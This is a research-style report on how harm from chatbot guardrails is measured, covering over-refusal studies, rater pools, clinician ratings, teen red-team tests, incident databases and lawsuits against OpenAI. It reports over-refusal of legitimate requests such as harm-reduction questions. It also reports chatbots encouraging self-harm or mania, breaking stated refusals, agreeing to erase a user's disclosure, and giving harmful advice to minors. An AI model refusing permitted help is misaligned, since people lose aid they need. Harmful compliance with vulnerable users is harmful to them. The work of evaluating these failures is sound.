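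The evidence here on survivors of abuse concerns poor answers more than refusals. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites an expert review of four models' advice on abuse through phones and online accounts, which found that 60 per cent of the answers lacked critical safety warnings. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants found some answers overwhelmingly long and wanted more emotional support. Refusals could also harm survivors. A woman who asks how tracking software hides on a phone may use the same words as a man who wants to install it. If the model refuses her, she may not dare to complain from a phone that her partner checks.

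People who live under an oppressive rule may also be harmed by refusals. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, 2026) found that 18 versions of language models refused 75 per cent of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. They often refused while acknowledging what was wrong with the rule.

These tests provide weaker evidence about people who write in less-served languages. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked their questions only in English, and DeepSeek's overall rates were similar in English and Chinese, but both are among the best-served languages. Someone whose language has few good health websites would probably lose more from each refusal, even at the same refusal rate.

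### What a measured harm would look like

These studies measure how often models refuse or how people feel about refusals. A refusal harms someone if it leaves them worse off than an answer would have, for instance because they never got help or relied on a worse source. To show this, a researcher needs to know what the person did after the refusal, how it turned out, and what would have happened if the model had answered.

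Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot refuses to explain the wheel filter to 1,000 people. Of these, 700 find good instructions elsewhere and 300 inject without a filter. If the chatbot had answered, only 100 would have injected without one. The refusals therefore account for 200 of the 300 unfiltered injections. If the chatbot's instructions would also have led 50 other people to use the filter wrongly and get no benefit from it, the net figure falls to 150.

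Developers can count the 1,000 refusals from their own records, but the rest happens after the conversation ends. The 300 are also the people least likely to reply to a survey about drug use. A trial that refused people in crisis at random would be hard to justify. Researchers could more easily defend one that assigned users to one of two reasonable refusal rules and asked them a few weeks later whether they had found help. A sudden change like the one in September 2025 offers a rough substitute if someone recorded outcomes before and after it.

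Researchers have also focused on other questions. Yildirim notes that the study did not measure unmet needs. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* states that no known study had evaluated language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools in addiction care. Safety tests commonly count a refusal of a risky request as a success, so developers have little reason to find out what the user did next.

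### Correcting for silence on both sides

In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, permissive outputs harmed 1,000 people and the company received five reports. Suppose it also received two reports of serious harm from refusals. If 1 per cent of the people seriously harmed by refusals reported it, there were 200 of them. If only 0.1 per cent did, there were 2,000, twice as many as permissive outputs harmed. If the company scaled up the five reports to 1,000 people but did not scale up the two reports about refusals, it would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that its guardrails were far too loose.

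Allowing for people who don't report harm therefore doesn't justify stricter guardrails in general. It makes the estimates of harm from refusals and harm from answers both larger and less certain, and the balance between them probably differs by subject. Explaining how to use a wheel filter adds little risk for someone who is going to inject drugs anyway, so a looser rule there seems likely to prevent more harm than it causes. The severe diet plans that ChatGPT gave to supposed 13-year-olds suggest that diet advice for children needs a stricter rule.

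In mental-health conversations, how a chatbot refuses may matter as much as how strict its rules are. Users in Tang and colleagues' study wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. Some of the professionals said clinicians do much the same, asking about a patient's plans and means before deciding how far to intervene. A chatbot that asked first might refuse fewer people by mistake and recognise more who were in danger, but it would have to ask people who already worry about being watched for more private information.

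## Raters, clinicians and testers who stand in for those affected

A developer that doesn't hear from the people its guardrails affect can ask others to judge on their behalf. It can pay members of the public to say whether an answer is harmful, or ask psychiatrists whether a reply to a suicidal user was sound. Outside groups can have testers pose as 13-year-olds. These people judge every answer they receive, so they can identify harms that victims don't recognise or report. But they have to recognise the harm themselves, and most of them are adults whom the answer doesn't endanger.

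### From many judgements to one label

Paid raters usually come from a contractor or a site such as Prolific, and the people recruited for a task form its rater pool. They read instructions, sometimes work through examples, and then judge fifty to several hundred conversations or images. In some tasks they apply a set policy, and in others they give their own opinion. Most such tasks have three to five people judge each conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The developer then treats the majority vote or the average as the correct label, and uses the labels to train or test a model.

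Majority voting works well when every rater can recognize the right answer and a few make careless mistakes, but it fails when only a few can recognize it. Suppose 100 raters judge three chatbot answers, and ten of the raters have had an eating disorder (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | "Unsafe" votes from the 10 | "Unsafe" votes from the other 90 | Share of all votes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
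| A recipe for soup | 0 | 2 | 2% | Safe |
| Tricks for feeling full on very little food | 9 | 9 | 18% | Safe |
| Encouragement to vomit after meals | 10 | 80 | 90% | Unsafe |

Nine of the ten recognise the second answer as dangerous, perhaps because they once used the same tricks, but its label is "safe". If the developer had drawn five of the hundred raters at random, there would have been a 58 per cent chance that none of them had had an eating disorder, and only a 4 per cent chance that most of them would choose "unsafe". Recruiting more raters in the same proportions would make the wrong label more certain.

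Majority votes can also make a guardrail too strict. Most raters might call an explanation of safer drug injection unsafe, outvoting the few who have injected drugs and know what people do without that information. The minority can be wrong too, since 18 per cent of raters could have misread an answer. The pattern of votes helps to distinguish informed raters, who tend to disagree with the majority on the same few answers, from careless ones, who disagree on all sorts of answers.

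### Three rater pools

Aroyo and colleagues, most of them at Google, built the DICES dataset to measure how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited Americans from several ethnic groups and three generations to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After they removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor-quality work, each conversation had 104 judgements. They counted a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions on subjects such as dangerous advice, bias and misinformation.

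Even with such a low bar for each rater, the majority was far more lenient than Google's safety experts. In 30 per cent of the conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4 per cent. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so the gap may partly reflect rules that most people don't share. Either way, a developer that replaced its experts with a majority vote would have a considerably looser guardrail.

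For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 adults born in 75 countries. They matched the British and American samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with the most workers on the Prolific platform wouldn't dominate the rest of the sample. The pool still leaned towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English. Each participant held about six conversations with chatbots and scored the answers. Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were widely split on whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, which averaged 54. Because participants chose the subjects and rated their own conversations, PRISM is better evidence of what different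 users want than of which answers endanger them.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters for their DIVE dataset, in 30 groups defined by gender, generation and ethnicity. The raters judged 1,000 images made by people trying to get image generators to produce harmful pictures. Each rater scored how harmful the image was to them and how harmful others would find it. When raters scored harm to themselves, a woman had a 55 per cent chance of giving a higher score than a man, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure was 57 per cent for Black raters compared with White raters, and 50.3 per cent for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. When they scored harm to others, the figures for gender and for Black and White raters fell to 52 and 53 per cent respectively.

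These small differences changed the labels of some images. To imitate an ordinary safety test, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everybody else. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed, about 5 to 6 per cent. The researchers had deliberately picked images that divided trained raters, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary images.

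### How well background predicts a judgement

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests from 0 (harmless) to 100. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27 per cent of the variation in scores. Characteristics of the raters, including demographics and psychological traits, explained 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the statistical model let them act in combination. Even 6.9 per cent is less than a tenth of the variation that the features of the requests left unexplained.

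Heavy social media users and people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher scores. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity, income, religion and sexual orientation didn't help predict scores on their own, although ethnicity slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

DIVE also suggests that most disagreement lies within groups. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among members of a group by their agreement with outsiders, so a score of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Women scored 1.04 and White raters 1.06. Young Black adults had the highest score, about 1.4, and a pool balanced only by age or only by ethnicity could easily under-represent them.

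The effect of raters' background seems to depend heavily on what they are judging. *Who and What?* (2026), which analysed why people label text differently, found that only one rater characteristic, the importance a person attaches to care as a moral value, mattered by itself in both its statistical models. About 40 per cent of the effects it found linked a rater characteristic to particular wording in the text. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reached a compatible result with the DICES data. The rules that described only one group's judgements applied mainly to the conversations on which that group differed from others.

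A person's age, sex or ethnicity is therefore a poor guide to how strictly they rate overall, but it can matter for how they rate a particular answer. A demographically balanced pool would have caught some of the biased images that the other raters passed. It wouldn't reliably include the ten raters in the invented example, because age and ethnicity are weak predictors of who has had an eating disorder. None of these four research teams lists disability among the characteristics it recorded, which is another gap.

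### People whom a balanced pool leaves out

Children are the most obvious group missing from the rater pools. PRISM accepted only adults, and the youngest raters in DIVE were 18. Adults can try to imagine how a 13-year-old would take an answer, but they read it with an adult's knowledge of when a chatbot is confidently wrong. People in the middle of a psychotic episode or a suicidal crisis are also unlikely to be doing paid rating work, and asking them to would be hard to justify.

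Raters also can't fully represent the people shown in an image, because they can see that a picture is sexual but can't tell whether it shows a real woman who never agreed to it, or whether her colleagues have seen it. Asking raters about harm to others, as DIVE did, encourages them to think about such people. *Just a strange pic* (2025), which analysed raters' comments on similar images, recommends keeping that question separate from harm to the rater. Even then, raters are guessing about a harm that the picture doesn't expose them to.

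Distressing content also drives away some of the people best placed to judge it. Rastogi and colleagues recruited only Prolific users who had opted in to harmful content, hid each image until the rater chose to see it, and let raters skip any image. These rules are humane, but they probably lower the harm scores, since a survivor of violence who finds such pictures unbearable will either not have opted in or have skipped them.

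Checks for careless work can remove people at the other extreme. Aroyo and colleagues dropped raters who gave every conversation the same label, and Rastogi and colleagues inspected the work of anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in about 50 images. Besides careless raters, such rules can catch people who sincerely object to very little, whose opinions would be useful to a developer worried about over-refusal.

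### Clinicians as raters

For medical subjects, developers can ask clinicians to stand in for the kinds of patients they have treated. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors contributed to the work described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal answers or advised on policy, and others rated responses. The psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses in difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

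How good that agreement is depends on how often the clinicians would have agreed by chance. If they call half of all responses undesirable, two people guessing at that rate would agree 50 per cent of the time, so 74 per cent agreement, the middle of the range, is 48 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they call only a fifth undesirable, guessing would produce 68 per cent agreement, and 74 per cent is only 19 per cent of the way from there to perfect agreement. OpenAI published how far the share of undesirable responses fell but not the share itself, so outsiders can't correct for chance.

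The comparison between the two models is more trustworthy than any single rating. If the same people rated both, differences in strictness should largely cancel out, because a strict clinician would be strict about both models. Strictness matters much more when a developer is deciding whether a particular response is acceptable or estimating what share of responses fail.

Averaging would solve the problem if the disagreement were random error. If every response had a right answer and clinicians made mistakes independently, agreement of 74 per cent would mean that each clinician was right about 85 per cent of the time, and a majority of three about 94 per cent of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against that assumption. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a shared scoring guide, then rated 360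 chatbot responses on eight qualities. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different standards. One prioritized avoiding direct harm and accepted responses that suggested professional help without claiming to be therapy. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat. The third wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 responses 2 out of 5 for how they explained the chatbot's limits. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 for this, the third nearly always gave a 2. The average of those two scores is 3, a middling rating that reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment. Three raters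 are too few to show how common each standard is among psychiatrists, but their disagreement shows that adding more raters might only change the mix of standards being averaged.

Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. Practising clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 using the scoring guide in *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. The guide's designers had cut down the questions and arranged them as a flow chart, which made the results more consistent but also settled some of the disputed issues in advance. Consistent ratings could still be wrong about what helps. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) point out in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* that nobody has shown that any clinical test of general-purpose chatbots predicts what happens to high-risk users.

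### Testers who pose as teenagers

Testers can find faults that raters never see, because they use the whole product, including its alerts and age checks. The most thorough recent example is *ChatGPT for Teens*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute. Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that runs the institute, published it in October 2026. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts from accounts they had registered mostly as 13- or 17-year-olds, about half before the teen version launched in August and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

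| Replies to those 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave either of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The teen version gave no medical or crisis resource in about a quarter of the cases that warranted one. The three-point fall in that row could be due to chance, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the test can't show that the teen settings caused the fall. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't need one.

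Several of ChatGPT's guardrails worked. It refused sexual and romantic role play, generally didn't give methods of self-harm, and declined to give a tester with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories. It was less reliable about violence. It said it wouldn't act out a scene in which a woman threatened to shoot herself, then acted it out in the next sentence. When a tester described hearing voices and later claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to erase the disclosure from its memory. Age prediction also failed. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13.

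During another conversation about psychosis, the tester saw a prompt to choose the better of two responses. If a real teenager had answered, OpenAI could have received a preference rating from someone who hadn't slept for four days.

The most disputed result concerns alerts to parents. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour. These conversations triggered no alerts, while accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four in total. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how alarming any single conversation is.

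OpenAI replied that the two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it said that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but didn't say how many. If there were six, for example, and none triggered an alert, that result would still be compatible with a system that caught up to 39 per cent of such conversations. The older accounts had both a longer history and a longer link, so we can't tell from them which mattered. OpenAI didn't switch on eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, partway through the second round of tests.

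The objection doesn't affect the findings about missing referrals or age prediction. But parents could easily have misunderstood the feature, because OpenAI mentioned the three-hour delay on its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. The institute didn't measure how often its scorers agreed, which matters more for judgements such as "talks like a friend" than for whether a reply names a hotline. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies and campaigns for stricter protection of children, so its interests could bias it in either direction.

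Software can also play the teenager, which allows far more conversations. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model acted them out in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The chatbots failed 43 per cent of the applicable safety criteria, or 25 per cent when their instructions said the user was a teenager. Mock and colleagues also copied conversations at a chosen point and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. Without the teenager instruction, pushing back against a refusal raised the failure rate on diagnosis, medication and drugs by 10 to 12 percentage points. A tester who accepts the first refusal would therefore overestimate how safe the chatbot is.

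Such results depend on how well the software imitates a person. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager in SAFE-Teen "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments, but no teenagers took part in that check. In *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025), psychotherapists complained that artificial patients accepted suggestions far more readily than real ones. The designers of a scenario can also misjudge how much danger it conveys. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who read simulated conversations agreed with the intended level of suicide risk in 72 per cent of their ratings. In most of the rest they saw less risk than intended, so a chatbot that fails to respond to such a conversation may have had little risk to detect.

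### From failed tests to people hurt

Tests like these measure exposure, meaning what a user would meet after typing certain words. The number of people hurt depends on two further quantities:

people harmed = people who have such a conversation × share who get a bad answer × share of those whom it leaves worse off

The tests measure only how often a chatbot's reply falls short, and only for prompts that the testers thought of. If 10,000 teenagers a month sent messages like the institute's 201 prompts, and 26 per cent got no medical or crisis resource, 2,600 teenagers would go without one. If one in ten of them would have found help through a referral, the omission harmed 260 people, and if one in a thousand would have, it harmed two or three. Working out how many people send such messages requires estimates like those OpenAI makes from its usage records, and working out how many are harmed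 requires following people up.

The last term could be small for referrals. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults who had used chatbots for emotional support and had had a recent mental-health problem, including suicidal thoughts for about half. Most had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and nearly all of those approved, but people who had seen it more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. A survey at one point in time can't establish that the suggestions caused the contact. If they did, the rise from 87 to 94 per cent in how often ChatGPT advised telling a trusted adult may have mattered more than the fall in how often it gave hotline numbers.

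### Changing who judges and how votes count

The easiest remedy is to publish the full distribution of votes. In the invented example, a developer would see that 18 per cent of raters called the diet tricks unsafe and could look into why. The developer would still need a rule for when to act. A guardrail that acted whenever any group objected would block many harmless answers. If 30 groups each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, and their errors were independent, at least one group would flag it 79 per cent of the time.

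Stratified recruitment fills set quotas from each group, as DIVE did. If half of the hundred raters had a history of eating disorders and voted as the ten did, 50 per cent of the panel would call the diet tricks unsafe instead of 18 per cent. Weighting gives the same result without new recruits, by counting each of the original ten votes nine times. But those ten people would then supply half the total weight, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from 36 equally weighted raters. Both methods require the developer to know which experience matters, and the PluriHarms results suggest asking about experiences such as online abuse as well as about age and ethnicity. How much extra say those at risk should have is a moral question that neither method can settle.

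Giving more say to people at risk wouldn't always make guardrails stricter. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to a user who was thinking of suicide. Three offered crisis resources or a handover to a human, and three focused on continuing the conversation. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the first three higher by an average of 1.3 places. For people with such thoughts, the gap was only half a place, and those with two or more signs of high risk hardly preferred the first three. Some participants had practical reasons to fear the consequences of telling a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to look after him if she were hospitalized.

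Their preference doesn't prove that a handover would harm them, since a person can resist help that would save their life. But clinicians who judge isolated replies may never learn about the husband. A standing panel of people who have been through such crises could tell a developer about obstacles like this before it writes a rule. The panel could also point out failures that outsiders would dismiss as minor. In the survey, generic or repetitive replies were associated with bad outcomes nearly as strongly as flattery.

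Panels also have selection effects. Everyone in the survey was an adult well enough to complete it, and 71 per cent were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Bereaved relatives could join a panel on behalf of users who have died, but many will never have seen the conversations.

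## Incident databases, lawsuits and compulsory reports

Incident databases, courts and regulators collect cases in which a chatbot allegedly harmed someone, whereas testers and clinicians judge what harm it could do. Such a case is better evidence than a failed test that a harm can happen, because it involves a real person and an outcome. It is a much worse guide to how often the harm happens, because several people have to act before a case becomes public.

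### How a harm becomes an entry

Most research on AI incidents uses three public databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which Sean McGregor began building in 2018, depends on volunteers to submit articles they read about incidents. An editor then decides whether each article describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions and relies mainly on the press. The OECD's automated monitor takes clusters of articles from a news-monitoring platform and uses language models to identify those that describe an incident.

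A few people make most of the submissions to the AIID. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most submitters send a single report, a handful send hundreds, and the busiest are or were editors of the database. The harms that go on record therefore depend partly on what those few people read.

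The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents at the time and the AIID 1,460, but the OECD figure includes many repeats. The monitor's software groups articles only when they appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit or a long feature months later can create a second entry. The framework paper searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID returned 12 entries for 2025, six of them about individual people.

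The framework treats such counts as a lower limit on the true number of harms. That seems safe for most kinds of harm, although the AIID accepts alleged harms and some allegations will be wrong.

### Two cases and six filters

The table applies the framework's six filters to two cases. The first is a real case from November 2024, when Google's Gemini told a student to die. In the second, which is invented, a woman in Lisbon talks to a companion chatbot every evening and gradually stops seeing her friends.

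| Filter | Gemini's message | The woman in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | The student reads it at once | She sees her friends a little less each month |
| Attribution: someone recognises an AI failure | The words are the chatbot's own | She blames her job |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | The chat is the record | Hundreds of pleasant chats, none alarming |
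| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The student has good reason to show people | She would have to show strangers her private life |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | The English-language press covers it | There is no article to pick up |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | One event, one system | No date and no single event |

The woman's case would probably fail at every filter, so fixing only one would achieve little. Even if her doctor asked about the chatbot and made the connection, the case would get no further than her medical notes.

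The framework lists six biases in this route: visibility, detection, incentives to disclose, appeal to the media, geography and language, and victim voice, meaning whether the person harmed can speak and will be heard. Harms are most likely to be recorded when they are sudden, dramatic and new, and happen to an articulate English speaker with resources. The framework's hypothetical example at the other extreme is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to pursue a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

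Victims' ability to make themselves heard may also affect the response after a case becomes public. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI got fuller responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users might get a blog post. But only 48 of the 962 incidents they studied had any recorded response.

Incident databases rarely record over-refusals. Their definitions are wide enough to include a refusal that hurts somebody, but a chatbot declining to answer seldom makes the news. Errors of excessive caution are recorded when they are dramatic. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. Police and reporters don't get involved when someone injects drugs without a filter because a chatbot wouldn't explain how to use one.

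### Children in the databases

The crisps case comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly could have. The OECD monitor supplied 86 per cent of them. Two researchers coded the harm to the child, the wider harm to society, and the failure that led most directly to the harm.

Harms to a child's dignity or identity were the most common (475 incidents), followed by psychological harms (409), loss of autonomy (135) and physical harms (85). Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation together made up 447 incidents, a third of the total. In 59 per cent of cases, the researchers attributed the main failure to how people had designed, deployed or governed the product. For example, Snap added a chatbot to an app used by many young teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable subjects with accounts registered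 to 13-year-olds. Technical faults in a model were the main failure in only 15 per cent of cases. The researchers conclude that most of the recorded harms can't be anticipated by testing models alone.

That may well be true, but the counts give it limited support. The coders' agreement on types of failure was 0.67, usually the minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The largest type, "violation of contextual norms", is also very broad. When a chatbot discusses sex with a 13-year-old, the model has arguably failed too.

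The mix of harms in the collection partly reflects which harms leave evidence. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used a commercial app to make fake nude pictures of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, but the pictures circulated in group chats, where people could find them and prosecutors could examine them. Dependence on a chatbot leaves no comparable evidence. The collection contains 316 cases of sexualisation and 79 of addiction or compulsive use, but the researchers warn against treating these counts as a ranking of how common the harms are.

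They also call the absence of any child's own account "a substantive gap in the harm picture rather than a methodological footnote". A journalist or lawyer usually starts from the event that made the case reportable, while a child could describe the months before it, including whether she had tried to tell an adult. The researchers didn't record which channel brought each case to light, so they can't say how many would have stayed hidden without a reporter.

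### What companies tell investors

Companies sometimes learn of a harm before the press does, and American securities law gives some of them a reason to mention it. Those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with the three incident databases and found 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filed reports both before and after. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings into 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of each.

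| The company's filings mentioned that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation.

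Even counting half the incidents as covered overstates the companies' disclosure, because a general warning was enough. The Gemini message counts as covered because filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned the risk of that kind of output. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but investors learned hardly anything more about particular cases, because only 23 incidents in the whole sample led a company to add wording specific to what had happened.

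Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies report a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. Tesla warns investors about its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap say little about people relying too heavily on their chatbots.

A company of Alphabet's size may leave an injury to one user out of a filing without meaning to conceal it, since such an injury seldom matters financially. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI, which doesn't file with the SEC, although the databases link it to more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. Every incident came from a public database, so those counted as undisclosed can't include harms that never reached the press.

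### Why companies hold back

The AIID asks companies to respond to incidents involving their products. Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8 per cent of the incidents added since the request began had a response by March 2025. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) asks why the organisations that understand AI failures best contribute so little.

McGregor attributes companies' reluctance to keep incident logs to liability. To win damages under American tort law, the civil law of injuries, a claimant must prove harm. An incident log would list harms and their causes, and the claimant's lawyers could demand it in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social-media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome. McGregor expects courts to apply the same reasoning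 to AI products. He writes that many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that when eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they cited the company's own admissions about an incident involving its AI agents and the software platform Hugging Face. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

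But shielding companies from lawsuits could also discourage disclosure, if Allmendinger and colleagues are right that the prospect of paying is the main reason harms get mentioned at all. McGregor proposes that a company's lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements without adding to its liability. That could make products safer, but outsiders would learn no more about how many people the products had hurt. He also advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because the politics are easier. Emotional or medical harm from chatbots would then have to wait.

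### Lawsuits as evidence

Court files can contain a long private conversation along with a record of what happened to the person, which no database has. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide after long discussions with ChatGPT. His father, Charbel, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek philosophers' term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions alone. He believes that ChatGPT convinced his son that a character like his was bound to suffer.

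There would be no reason for a filter to block either word, and a test that scores one reply at a time might pass every message. If the father is right, the harm came from repetition. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* draws the same lesson from the death of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a persona on Character.AI, a companion-chatbot service. A single transcript can reveal a fault of this kind, which ratings, benchmarks and short staged conversations would be unlikely to reveal.

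A transcript is strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote but much weaker evidence of what caused a death. Someone already in danger may lead a chatbot towards dark subjects, in which case the conversation is partly a symptom. The family's lawyers also choose which passages the complaint presents. Courts can investigate further than journalists because they can order people to produce medical records, testify under oath, and hand over internal documents showing what the company knew.

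Very few harms lead to a lawsuit. Lawyers for injured people in the United States usually work for a share of the damages, so an injury has to be serious enough for that share to cover years of work. Someone must also have the chats. If the user has died, that person must be a relative with the legal right to sue, who usually has only a couple of years to file.

The plaintiffs' motion to group the California cases against OpenAI discusses eight of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog run mostly by law professors, notes that five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

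Living people do sue, generally after a disaster. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his mania. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Before suing, both men had to survive and recover enough to work out what had happened.

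Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a Chinese woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. The case resembles that of the invented man who fell ill after following a chatbot's schedule for coming off a drug, but the outcome was much worse. If she had had one bad seizure and gone back to her usual dose, there would probably be no lawsuit, and perhaps nobody would have looked at the schedule.

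Third parties face a further obstacle because they normally learn what a chatbot told someone else only if investigators obtain the conversation. One woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

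None of these suits is about an over-refusal. A company generally has no legal duty to answer a question, so a person harmed by a refusal usually has no grounds to sue. Lawsuits can show that a guardrail was too loose, but however many are filed, they can't show whether guardrails are too strict.

### The chatbot cases in December 2026

At the end of January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered that the California cases against OpenAI be coordinated so that they could share discovery and legal rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By 1 December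 there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

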